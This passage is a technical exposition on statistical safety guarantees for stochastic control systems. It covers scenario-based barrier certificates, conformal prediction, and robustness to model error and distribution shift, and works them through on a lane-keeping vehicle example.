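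Where "for every" appears in a guarantee matters here too. Suppose a vehicle can start from 20 positions, and every data set leads to a false bound at exactly one of them, with each position equally likely. For every position, the bound there is true with probability 0.95, but the probability that the bound is true for every position is zero. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) calls the first, weaker kind of guarantee state-pointwise and the second, stronger kind state-uniform. The pointwise kind does not directly extend to several steps, because a path moves through many states and may reach one where the bound is false.

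Refusals to certify a bound also count as successes in the sampling confidence. In the definition that Wu and colleagues use, δ limits the probability that a procedure certifies a bound *and* the bound is false. If a procedure with δ = 0.05 certifies a bound for only one data set in ten, up to half of its certificates could be false.

### Testing without a single failure

The simplest procedure ignores the model and counts failures. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05:

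(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A hundred clean trials give a limit of about 0.03, and 3,000 give about 0.001. A tester needs about three million clean trials to support a claim of one failure in a million.

A trial here is a whole trip, which lasts 100 steps for the lane vehicle. Showing by testing alone that the vehicle fails on at most 0.13% of trips, the reference value from the earlier calculation, takes 2,303 trips without a failure. The vehicle meets this requirement, with a failure probability of about 0.0008, but has only about a 16% chance of completing that many trips without a failure. A tester can allow for some failures by running a longer test. One failure in n trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7/n on the failure probability, and two give about 6.3/n.

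The tester must fix n in advance. Suppose a company wants 300 clean trials, which would support a limit of 0.01 on the failure probability, and restarts the count after each failure. A vehicle with a failure probability of 0.02 will eventually pass, after about 21,000 trials on average. The final 300 trials look the same as a test with n fixed in advance, so an assessor needs the record of the earlier ones.

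A valid test can still produce mostly false certificates if most of the candidates are bad. Thirty trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.095 on the failure probability. If every vehicle that companies submit has a failure probability of 0.1, about 4% will pass, and every certificate will be false. The procedure still has 95% sampling confidence because it issues no certificate to the other 96%.

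Testing whole trips requires many trips because it uses no knowledge of how the vehicle works. An engineer who trusts the steering law can learn from each push, and ten trips contain 1,000 of them. Suppose their sample standard deviation is 0.1 metres. If the pushes are Gaussian with mean 0, the 95% upper limit on the true standard deviation is about 0.104 metres. Using that limit and adding up the risk over 100 steps gives a failure probability of at most 0.0027. Testing alone would need about 1,100 trips without a failure to reach the same bound. But this result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption, because the calculation depends on how often very large pushes occur, and 1,000 observations provide little information about that.

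### Certificates from sampled disturbances

Several recent methods still assume the dynamics are known but drop the assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. *Scenario optimisation*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proposed in 2006, takes a condition that should hold for every possible disturbance and enforces it only for sampled disturbances.

The simplest case is to find the smallest w such that no recorded push exceeds w metres, which is the largest recorded push. With M recorded pushes and one new one, each of the M + 1 is equally likely to be the largest, so the new push exceeds w with probability 1/(M + 1), averaged over all possible records. The zero-failure formula again gives a statement with sampling confidence. After 299 pushes, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of later pushes will exceed w, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

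A certificate has more than one adjustable number. If the problem is convex and has m of them, at most m of the samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. A new disturbance can violate the condition only if it would have been one of those determining samples, which has an average probability of at most m/(M + 1). A sample size that is enough for the nested guarantee is

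M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

Under this formula, increasing the sampling confidence takes relatively few extra samples. With 15 coefficients, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million takes only 60% more samples, whereas dividing ε by ten takes ten times as many. There is rarely a good reason to accept a δ as large as 0.05 with this method.

Wu and colleagues apply the formula to barrier certificates. In their first example, the system has two state variables and must stay in a disc of radius 1. The disturbance can be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, but about 95% of draws lie within 0.18 of zero. They search for a polynomial h that is positive only inside the disc. At every state in the disc and for each sampled disturbance, the value of h after one step must be at least 0.99 times its previous value. If h is positive, it therefore stays positive after one step under every sampled disturbance, and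 under a new disturbance with probability at least 1 − ε. From a state where h is positive, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

They set δ to 0.001, which gives a sampling confidence of 99.9%. The table shows four of their runs with polynomials of degree 4, which have 15 coefficients. The sample sizes are the smallest the formula allows.

| ε per step | Samples | Safe for five steps with probability at least | Share of the disc certified | Time |
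|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 0.03 | 86% | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.1 | 439 | 0.59 | 69% | 10 seconds |
| 0.05 | 877 | 0.77 | 67% | 29 seconds |
| 0.01 | 4,382 | 0.95 | 65% | 7.7 minutes |

For comparison, a worst-case search over every disturbance from −0.6 to 0.6 certified 45% of the disc with polynomials of degree 8 and none of it with degree 4. The sampled method covers more of the disc but gives a weaker guarantee, since the worst-case certificate guarantees safety forever. The sampled method also needs more computation over longer horizons. A failure probability of at most 0.01 over 100 steps would require an ε of about 0.0001 per step and about 436,000 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation.

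The sampled method certified nothing on a model of a jet engine, even with ε = 0.99. It gives a rare disturbance in the sample the same weight as a common one, so a few large draws can rule out every certificate. The lane vehicle would have the same problem, because the largest of 299 pushes is typically about 0.3 metres, three times what its steering can absorb indefinitely.

Wu and colleagues therefore tried a second method that resembles the additive rule for the lane vehicle. It limits the *average* rise of the certificate over the samples and adds an allowance for sampling error. In the first example, with degree 8, the permitted rise per step was 0.0107, compared with 0.0007 when they assumed the disturbance distribution was known. The allowance of 0.01 accounts for the difference. This method worked for the jet engine, but its guarantee is pointwise and covers only one step. Even if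 it could be extended to 100 steps, the allowance alone would add up to 1 and make the bound vacuous. Dividing the allowance by ten multiplies the required number of samples by a hundred. With the settings used in the first example, the formula already requires more than 20 million samples.

For infinite horizons, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* applies the scenario formula only to the steps before the system reaches a robust invariant set. In the earlier disc example, this raised the certified share of the disc from 10% to 87%, although the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever falls to 0.63 for states that need fifteen steps to reach that set.

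The implementation draws two separate samples, one to fix part of the optimisation problem and the other to certify the result. The samples must be separate because m has to include every quantity chosen using the certifying data. An engineer who tries several forms of certificate on one data set and reports the best has made a choice that the formula doesn't account for.

### What these methods still assume

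Both methods of Wu and colleagues require exact knowledge of the dynamics, meaning how the next state depends on the current state and the disturbance. They also assume that disturbances lie in a bounded set, which excludes Gaussian noise, and that the samples and future disturbances are all drawn independently from one distribution. Pushes recorded in a single windy hour are not independent, so 4,382 of them may contain no more information than a few dozen recorded on separate days, and the formula does not account for this. If the wind changes after the recording, future pushes will also no longer come from the same distribution as the samples.

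Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, verify safety without knowing the system's dynamics, using room temperature as their example. They sample states at random, observe several possible next states from each, and fit a certificate to the results. They need Lipschitz constants for the certificate conditions to cover the states between samples, and an upper limit on the variance of the certificate's next value. Neither can be determined from data alone, because an unknown system might behave quite differently in a small region with no samples.

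As with a grid, the number of sampled states needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. Going from one variable to three can require about 10,000 times as many samples.

Wu and colleagues also question how later papers in this line of work use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error in an average over samples. The inequality applies to a function chosen before the samples are seen, but the search chooses the certificate afterwards, so it tends to favour one that looks better on those samples than it is in general. The step may be repairable, but it needs an argument that covers all the candidate certificates at once.

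### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen probability. It needs neither a model of the dynamics nor Lipschitz constants. For example, if a vehicle's software predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second and the engineer accepts a miss rate of α = 0.05, the margin will contain the pedestrian's actual position with probability at least 0.95.

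1. She chooses a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, here the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions.
2. She computes the score for n predictions on data that the software did not learn from. These are the calibration scores. Suppose that n = 99.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the one whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 1.2 metres.
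4. Around each new prediction, she draws a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres. The pedestrian will be inside it with probability at least 0.95.

The proof is short. The new score, which nobody has seen yet, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It is therefore no greater than the 95th smallest calibration score with probability 95/100. (Ties can only raise this probability.)

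This argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the scores would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. Successive predictions during one encounter are generally not exchangeable, because an error now makes a similar error a moment later more likely.

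The quality of the software affects the size of the circle but not the guarantee. The amount of data, however, limits what can be guaranteed. With fewer than 19 scores, the rank required for 95% exceeds n, and the only valid circle is infinitely large. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 scores, so conformal prediction, like counting clean trials, needs more data to guarantee a lower failure rate.

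Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to build an alarm in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches a robot and stops any run that looks unsafe, which flags the robot's state at that moment as a data point. The score of a state is its distance to the nearest other flagged state. The alarm sounds when the robot comes close enough to a flagged state. On average, it misses at most a chosen fraction of unsafe runs. Each unsafe run contributes only one state, so neighbouring moments of the same run do not count as separate evidence.

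The guaranteed number is the share of unsafe runs that the alarm misses, not the probability that a run becomes unsafe. If one run in 100 becomes unsafe and the alarm misses 10% of those, one run in 1,000 becomes unsafe without warning. An alarm that sounded constantly would meet the same guarantee, so a user also needs to know how often it gives false alarms. The guarantee applies to the controller that the person watched. If the robot starts to avoid the flagged region, its remaining failures may happen elsewhere.

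A margin around one prediction does not guarantee safety for a whole trip. If a vehicle relies on ten predictions in a row, each with a miss rate of 0.05, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 0.5. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) requires a smaller miss rate at each step so that the whole horizon meets the target.

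### Average over data sets

The 95% for the pedestrian is a *marginal* guarantee, meaning an average over the calibration data, among other things. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) describes marginal coverage as the expected value, over the calibration data, of the coverage that each data set gives.

An engineer calibrates once and keeps the same circle. With 99 calibration scores, the probability that her circle covers less than 95% of later cases is 0.44, and the probability that it covers less than 90% is 0.025. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, likewise warn that a 90% target may yield about 85% coverage when the calibration set is small.

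She can turn this average guarantee into a nested one by using a larger score. If she uses the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th, the circle covers at least 95% of later cases with a sampling confidence of 96%. If she uses the largest score, 59 scores are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in the zero-failure case.

Lee and colleagues chose the nested form because their cruise control keeps one calibration set throughout a drive. They use a simpler and looser correction, which would need more than 600 scores for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. In their simulations, a car follows another whose acceleration is uncertain. They ran 10,000 trials, each with a fresh calibration set, and the car stayed safe often enough in 99.97% of them, while the required confidence was 85%. The controller could still accelerate an average of 5.9 metres per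 second squared harder than one designed for the worst case.

This confirms that the guarantee is cautious when its assumptions hold, but it is weaker evidence about real traffic. The model treats the lead car's acceleration as independent from one step to the next, whereas a real driver who has started to brake usually keeps braking.

The correction applies to *split* conformal prediction, which sets calibration data aside, as in the pedestrian example. *Full* conformal prediction, which Feldman and colleagues use, saves data by using the same points for fitting and calibration. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, the full method's coverage can be arbitrarily poor for a particular data set, even though its average coverage over data sets is correct.

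### Average over situations

Marginal coverage also averages over situations, and no choice of rank fixes this. Suppose the vehicle makes 1,000 predictions, 950 in clear air and 50 in fog, and the circle misses 25 times in each condition. With 50 misses in total, average coverage is the promised 95%, but coverage in fog is only 50%.

An average does limit how common such situations can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any fraction q, coverage is at least 1 − α/q in all but a fraction q of situations. With α = 0.05 and q = 0.1, coverage is at least 50% in 90% of situations. For q below 0.05, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. If fog made up at most 5% of situations, the circle could miss every pedestrian in fog and still reach 95% coverage overall, provided it never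 missed in clear air.

Colombo obtains a tighter bound by measuring how much coverage varies between situations. On four standard data sets with a 95% target, the estimated variance was between about 0.007 and 0.015. If these estimates were exact, the bound would rise from 50% to between 58% and 70%. Allowing for error in the estimates reduces these percentages.

Ideally, coverage would be 95% in every situation separately. But according to a theorem cited in *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025), any method that achieves this from finite data, with no assumptions about the distribution, must return infinitely wide intervals. An exact combination of light, fog and speed may never occur twice, so past data cannot rule out huge errors at that combination.

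A practical compromise is to calibrate separately for a few groups of situations. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) does this for robots by dividing the possible inputs into regions in advance and giving each region its own margin and guarantee. The vehicle would then use a larger circle in fog, based only on errors made in fog. Calibrating that circle for 95% coverage requires at least 19 such errors, or about 380 predictions in total if 5% are made in fog.

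The guarantee for each group is still an average, so the margin for fog may be too wide for mist and too narrow for dense fog. A language model that filters its answers with a single threshold has the same problem. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee averages over prompts, and instead lets the threshold vary with features of the prompt. In either case, someone has to decide in advance which differences matter, and the guarantee does not protect situations they did not separate.

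## What model error and distribution shift do to a guarantee

The certificates for the lane vehicle are theorems that assume noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the wind on the road causes larger deviations than this, the theorems are still true but no longer apply to the vehicle. Its failure probability may still be below ε or far above it, and we can't tell which from the proof.

The model's transition law can differ from the real one for two reasons. A *model error* is a difference that was there from the start, such as a noise figure estimated from too few recordings. A *distribution shift* is a change in the real environment after the engineer fitted the model, such as a windier season. Better data can correct a model error, but data collected before a shift cannot reveal it. Both affect the guarantee in the same way, because the proof assumes a transition law that differs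 from the one the vehicle follows.

### How errors build up over steps

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. Suppose that, from every safe state, the real and modeled distributions of the next state are at most η apart. How far apart can the two failure probabilities be after T steps?

Imagine a modelled vehicle and a real one that start in the same state. Since the two laws have at least 1 − η of their probability in common, we can draw both next states together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − η, while each vehicle still follows its own law. Mathematicians call this *coupling*. If the two next states are identical, we can repeat the step from there. The vehicles therefore stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T, and in that case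 either both fail or neither does. It follows that

|real failure probability − modelled failure probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^T ≤ Tη

No better bound holds for every system. If failure is impossible in the model but the real system fails with probability η at each step, their probabilities of failure within T steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − η)^T.

The bound works well for rare events that the model leaves out. If a tyre bursts with probability one in a million per step, η is 0.000001 and the allowance over 100 steps is at most 0.0001, which raises the exponential certificate's bound from 0.0055 to 0.0056.

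The coupling bound works badly for small errors in the noise. If the real standard deviation is 0.11 metres instead of 0.10, η is about 0.046, and the bound allows the failure probability over 100 steps to change by as much as 1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. Yet adding up the risk at each step, as in the reference calculation, shows that the failure probability is at most 0.0074. The coupling bound is so much higher because it counts every disagreement between the two vehicles as a possible failure, although most of the extra spread only moves the real vehicle a few millimetres further. To keep the coupling bound below 0.001, we would need to know the standard deviation to within about 0.002%, which would take more than a billion recorded pushes.

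Bounds of this kind also determine how much data a learning system needs. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) studies a *shield*, software that checks an agent's proposed actions and replaces those that are too risky. One version estimates the transition law from experience. Its risk check is reliable if, for every state and action, the estimate is within ε′/H of the true law in total variation, where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and ε′ is the risk it may allow. The number of times the agent must try each action in each state grows with (H/ε′)², so looking twice as far ahead takes four times as much data. With H = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, that factor alone is 100 million.

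An earlier paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), measures the gap between two laws differently, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate the safety probability over n steps to within ε, it assumes a divergence of at most ε²/(2n²) at each step. For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁹. Noise of 0.11 in place of 0.10 gives a divergence of 0.0097, about two million times the limit. The paper calls the assumption "quite strong" but adds that the limit may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

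### The lane vehicle in stronger wind

A certificate can also be checked directly against the new noise. For B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)) and a standard deviation of 0.11, the expected next value is

E[B(next offset)] = 1.114 × exp(8.036x² − 8)

The coefficient of x² is now above 8, so the expected value rises from every safe offset, by as much as 0.154 at the edge of the lane. The additive bound exceeds 1 after seven steps. In the family exp(k(x² − 1)), the expected value can fall near the edge only if k is below 0.095 divided by the noise variance. That limit is 9.5 for a noise standard deviation of 0.10 and 7.85 for 0.11. The certificate's k of 8 is below the first limit but above the second.

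A guarantee that has lapsed may still be true. With noise of 0.11, the failure probability is roughly 0.004, so the old bound of 0.0055 still holds, although the certificate no longer proves it. With noise of 0.15, the vehicle has a 0.0037 probability of being over the limit at step 100, and the probability of failure over the whole trip is far above 0.0055.

An engineer who learns of the stronger wind can choose a smaller k. The table gives bounds over 100 steps, using the additive rule for the exponential certificates and the multiplicative rule for x².

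| Method | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.11 | Noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 8 | 0.0055 | Vacuous | Vacuous |
| Exponential, k = 6.4 | 0.013 | 0.021 | Vacuous |
| Exponential, k = 3.3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| x² | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Adding up the steps | 0.0013 | 0.0074 | 0.37 |

The certificates that give the lowest bounds under the expected noise are the first to fail when the noise is stronger. Setting k to 6.4 in advance more than doubles the bound in normal wind, but the guarantee still holds if the noise is a tenth stronger. The x² certificate gives the loosest bound in normal wind but tolerates the most extra noise. Over ten steps with noise of 0.15, the additive rule gives it a valid bound of 10 × 0.0225 = 0.225, while the certificate with k = 8 is already vacuous after one step. The x² bound is still loose, since adding up those ten steps gives about 0.007.

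The x² certificate tolerates errors in the noise model that leave the mean and variance unchanged, because it uses nothing else about the noise. Suppose that at each step, independently, the vehicle has a 1% chance of being pushed exactly 1 metre, left or right with equal probability, and otherwise isn't pushed. This noise has mean 0 and variance 0.01, like the original. The vehicle stays in the centre until the first push and then fails, so its failure probability over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. This equals the bound that x² gives under the multiplicative rule, so no proof that uses only the mean and variance can give a smaller one.

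Controllers involve a similar trade-off. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, with Gaussian noise of known strength. With a permitted failure probability of 20% over 20 steps, a safety filter based on martingale bounds failed in 0.36% of 5,000 runs. Their own filter, which bounds the risk more tightly, failed in 7.7%. The martingale filter could probably tolerate stronger noise, but nobody has certified that it can. At a permitted probability of 1%, however, it could find no acceptable action, whereas the tighter filter still worked.

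### Guarantees over a set of laws

Engineers can build tolerance into the guarantee itself by requiring the bound to hold for every probability law in a chosen set, called an *ambiguity set*. The guarantee for the drone of unknown mass in the first section had this form.

For a finite chain, the set can consist of an interval for each transition probability. At each step, the backward recursion then uses the probabilities within those intervals that make failure most likely. Suppose that, in the three-state chain, each probability for a vehicle in the centre or at the edge could be wrong by up to 0.05. With one step left, the worst-case failure probability at the edge is 0.25. With two steps left, it is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325 at the edge and 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 in the centre. With three steps left, it is 0.85 × 0.0375 + 0.15 × 0.325, or about 0.081, in the centre, compared with 0.044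 in the original chain. The coupling bound with η = 0.05 is looser, at 0.187, because it does not distinguish errors that lead out of the lane from those that do not.

A certificate covers an ambiguity set if the expected-decrease condition holds for every distribution in the set. For the exponential certificates, only the largest standard deviation needs checking, because B curves upwards and a wider bell curve gives it a higher expected value. So the bound of 0.021 for k = 6.4 covers every standard deviation up to 0.11. It also covers wind that rises and falls during the trip, since the condition applies to each step separately. But each push must have mean 0 whatever came before it. A steady crosswind that adds 2 centimetres to every push breaks this requirement, and adding up the steps then gives a failure probability of up to 0.024, even with a standard deviation of 0.10.

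*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption about the shape of the noise. It uses quadratic certificates for linear systems, and its ambiguity set contains every distribution with mean 0 and a covariance close enough to an estimated one. With a single source of noise, closeness is the difference between the two standard deviations. A radius of 0.01 around the lane model therefore allows any distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.11, and the certificate x² gives a bound of 0.70.

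Another option is to limit how far each outcome can move. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest β such that the first can be turned into the second without moving any outcome by more than β. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the real disturbance distribution is within β of the modelled one, every real failure corresponds to a modelled run that fails or comes close to failing. The highest failure probability among all distributions within β of the model is therefore at most the modelled probability of entering a failure set enlarged to include these near-failures.

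For the lane vehicle, suppose each real push differs from the modelled push by up to 1 centimetre. The steering removes a tenth of any accumulated difference at every step, so the real vehicle is never more than 10 centimetres from the modelled one. If the real vehicle reaches 1 metre, the modelled vehicle must be at 0.9 metres or more. Adding up the probability that the modelled vehicle is that far out at each of the 100 steps gives a bound of 0.0087 on the probability that the real vehicle reaches 1 metre.

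| Laws that the guarantee covers | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Gaussian pushes with mean 0 and standard deviation up to 0.11 | 0.021 |
| Pushes of any shape with mean 0 and standard deviation up to 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian pushes with standard deviation 0.10, each displaced by up to 0.01 metres | 0.0087 |
| Any law within a total variation distance of 0.046 from the model | 0.99 |

These sets overlap only partly. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 metres lies outside every ∞-Wasserstein set of finite radius around Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. Turning the smaller noise into the larger means increasing every disturbance by a tenth, and because Gaussian disturbances have no upper limit, neither do the increases. If we clip both distributions at four standard deviations, a radius of 0.04 metres is enough, but the resulting bound is about 0.9. Readers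 of a "distributionally robust" guarantee therefore still have to check whether its set includes the errors that are likely on this road.

### Shields built from samples

An ambiguity set can also come from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) records how often each action leads from one state to another and puts a confidence interval around every transition probability. For instance, if a vehicle at the edge of its lane left the lane in 40 of 200 recorded steps, the 95% interval for that probability would run from about 0.15 to 0.26.

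Their shield gives the agent a budget that starts at the permitted failure probability. The agent may choose only actions for which the budget is not expected to rise, even under the worst law in the set. The budget must be 1 in any unsafe state and large enough elsewhere for the best policy to stay within it. The budget is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale under every law in the set, like the gambler's fortune, so the failure probability cannot exceed the starting budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this for any agent that obeys the shield, including one that is still learning. If the intervals contain the true law with 95% confidence, this bound holds with the same confidence.

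The experiments covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it wherever they could be built. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, and the agents earned lower rewards until more data narrowed them. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which could expose a bad shield but could not confirm a small failure rate. Even with no violations, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.18, so the support for smaller rates comes from the theorem.

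The theorem depends on knowing which transitions are possible. If nobody has seen a vehicle go straight from the centre of the lane to a ditch, we can infer from the data that this is rare, but not that it never happens. The usual workaround, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues adopt in some experiments, is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, so that with enough samples it is unlikely that one has been missed. The rules of a board game may justify this assumption, but on a road it would exclude burst tyres and other events much rarer than the chosen minimum.

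### A filter tested under the wrong noise

Cherenson and colleagues built their bound into a safety filter that runs while the system operates. The system normally uses a fast controller and has a cautious backup. At every time step, the filter tests several possible times for handing over to the backup, simulating 1,000 runs with the modelled noise for each. A run counts as a failure if it comes within a margin of the unsafe set, and the margin grows with the radius β. From the number of failures, the filter computes an upper limit on the failure probability for each handover time, then selects the latest one that meets the requirement.

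In one simulation, a racing car drove half-laps of the Barcelona circuit at about 190 kilometres per hour, with disturbances derived from recorded laps. The filter's model was wrong because it left out both the measurement error in the position of the track boundary and the effect of the car's earlier control inputs on the disturbances. The car stayed on the track in 76% of 50 runs without the filter and 92% with it. The backup was in control only 2.3% of the time, and the filter reduced average speed by less than 2%. In a simulation of an F-16 fighter jet in a narrow canyon, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 40% to 88%.

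These are large improvements under a deliberately wrong model, but they do not confirm the guarantee. The permitted failure probability for the car was 10%, and four failures in 50 runs are consistent with that but also with a rate as high as 17%. The proof requires a backup controller that engineers have already verified, whereas the ones for the car and the jet were designed by hand without verification. The proof also covers each of the filter's decisions separately, so a guarantee for a whole drive would need a smaller risk allowance at each step.

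The same paper measured how a larger ambiguity set affects safety and travel time. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal past two obstacles from 25 random starts. Increasing β from 0.01 to 0.5 raised the share of safe runs from 92% to 96%, a difference of one run, and lengthened the average trip from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

### From model to simulator

An engineer with a detailed simulator can measure how wrong a simple model is. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to bound the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's, for each state and control input. The engineer can then treat the simulator as the simple model plus a disturbance no larger than this bound, and design a controller using standard worst-case methods.

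The network learns from finitely many states and inputs, so Sangeerth and Jagtap add an allowance for the points in between, based on Lipschitz constants. In their example of a small wheeled robot, the learned gap was at most 0.11 in one direction, and by their formula the allowance adds about 0.2, while the robot can move only 0.3 in a single step. They also estimate two of the three Lipschitz constants from data, so their claim to cover every state depends on those estimates.

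Simulators usually include random effects, and a controller that ignores them can fail. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tests a robot controller designed with an earlier gap function for simulators without randomness. In a simulator with random effects, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision.

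Their new function bounds the gap between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state, with a stated confidence. With noise of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the lane vehicle's failure probability is more than a hundred times higher, but this gap would be zero at every offset because the average next offset is still 0.9 times the current one. A controller therefore needs a separate limit on how widely the simulator's outcomes scatter. The confidence argument also treats each state and input separately, so it gives only the weaker, pointwise kind of guarantee from the previous section.

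Both papers assume that the simulator is close to reality. They measure the gap between the model and the simulator, but not the gap between the simulator and the road. This is progress if the simulator is much closer to real driving than the model is, but no simulator run can establish that.

### Coverage and clean trials under shift

Conformal prediction assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, and a shift breaks this assumption. The loss is at least easy to bound. Coverage is the probability of a single event, so if the law of the new errors is within η of the old one in total variation, coverage can fall by at most η and is still at least

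1 − α − η

If the prediction software's errors follow a bell curve and become a tenth larger, η is about 0.046. A 95% margin for the pedestrian's position is then guaranteed to cover at least 90.4% of cases on average, and would actually cover about 92.5%. For ten predictions in a row, the upper bound on the chance of at least one miss rises from 0.5 to 0.96.

The loss is more serious for claims about rare events. With α = 0.001, the same shift allows a miss rate of 0.047, which is 47 times the promised rate. Shift also weakens limits based on clean test records. Three million trips without a failure support a limit of one failure in a million trips, but only for trips like those in the test. If the distribution of future trips may differ by 0.001 in total variation, because one trip in a thousand will meet a condition the test never included, the limit rises to 0.001001. Almost all of that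 comes from the possible shift, so another three million clean trips would hardly change it.

### What has changed

The examples so far concern the noise, where the effect of an error depends on which property has changed. Fochesato and colleagues distinguish a wrong *range* of disturbances from a wrong law. A wrong law alters a finite-horizon probability by some amount, whereas a wrong range can invalidate an infinite-horizon guarantee altogether. This would happen to the lane vehicle if the largest push were slightly above 0.1 metres instead of slightly below. To guard against this, they enlarge the assumed range by the largest possible error and design for the enlarged range.

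If *starting conditions* change, a guarantee for every start still holds as long as trips begin within the stated set, but a guarantee on the average over starts can fail. If one trip in ten began close to the edge of the lane, instead of one in 100 as in the earlier example, the average failure probability would rise from about 0.0006 to 0.0051, although neither the vehicle nor the road had changed. The guarantee of 0.05 for every start would still hold.

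Changes in the dynamics can do more damage than changes in the noise. Suppose wear in the steering makes it remove only a twentieth of the offset at each step instead of a tenth. The pushes are the same, but their effects last longer, so the long-run standard deviation of the offset grows from 0.23 to 0.32 metres. Adding up 100 steps gives a failure probability of up to 0.18, compared with 0.0013 before the wear. An ambiguity set that contains only noise laws does not cover this change, however large the set is, and a recording of the wind would show nothing unusual.

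The deployed system can also cause a shift. A new controller visits states that the old one avoided, so both shields above need data on every state and action, not only those that were common in the past. With such data, the guarantee still holds when the agent's behaviour changes, but not when the surroundings start to respond differently. If other drivers learn that automated vehicles always brake for them and start cutting in more often, the deployment has changed the transition law, and data collected beforehand cannot include that change.

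An *adversary* chooses the conditions deliberately. The robust recursion assumes an opponent who picks the worst law in the set at every step, so it covers any adversary who has to stay within the set. The bound of 0.0087 covers an attacker who can push the lane vehicle by an extra centimetre per step, but not one who can also feed false readings to the camera. That attacker has every reason to use the false readings, because the engineer left them out of the set.

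### Is the size of the set just another guess?

The main objection to all these methods is that they replace one unproved assumption with another. An engineer who once assumed that the noise was 0.10 now assumes that it is at most 0.11, and no theorem shows that next winter's wind will stay within that bound. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known. They add that when it is not, an engineer can treat it as a tuning parameter that trades performance against robustness, which they note is common in the field. But a radius tuned until the vehicle drives well gives no information about the weather, so a failure probability computed from it has no clear connection to how often the vehicle will fail on the road.

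The usual reply is that the set makes the assumption explicit and partly testable. The claim that the standard deviation is at most 0.11 is easy to test, since about 700 pushes, or a little over a minute of driving, are enough to tell 0.12 from 0.11 fairly reliably if the noise is Gaussian. Claims about rare large pushes are much harder to test. If each step has a 1% chance of a 1-metre push and otherwise no push, a record of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no pushes, and the estimated variance would then be zero. Any test also covers only the period of the recordings, which monitoring during operation can extend to the present but not into the future.

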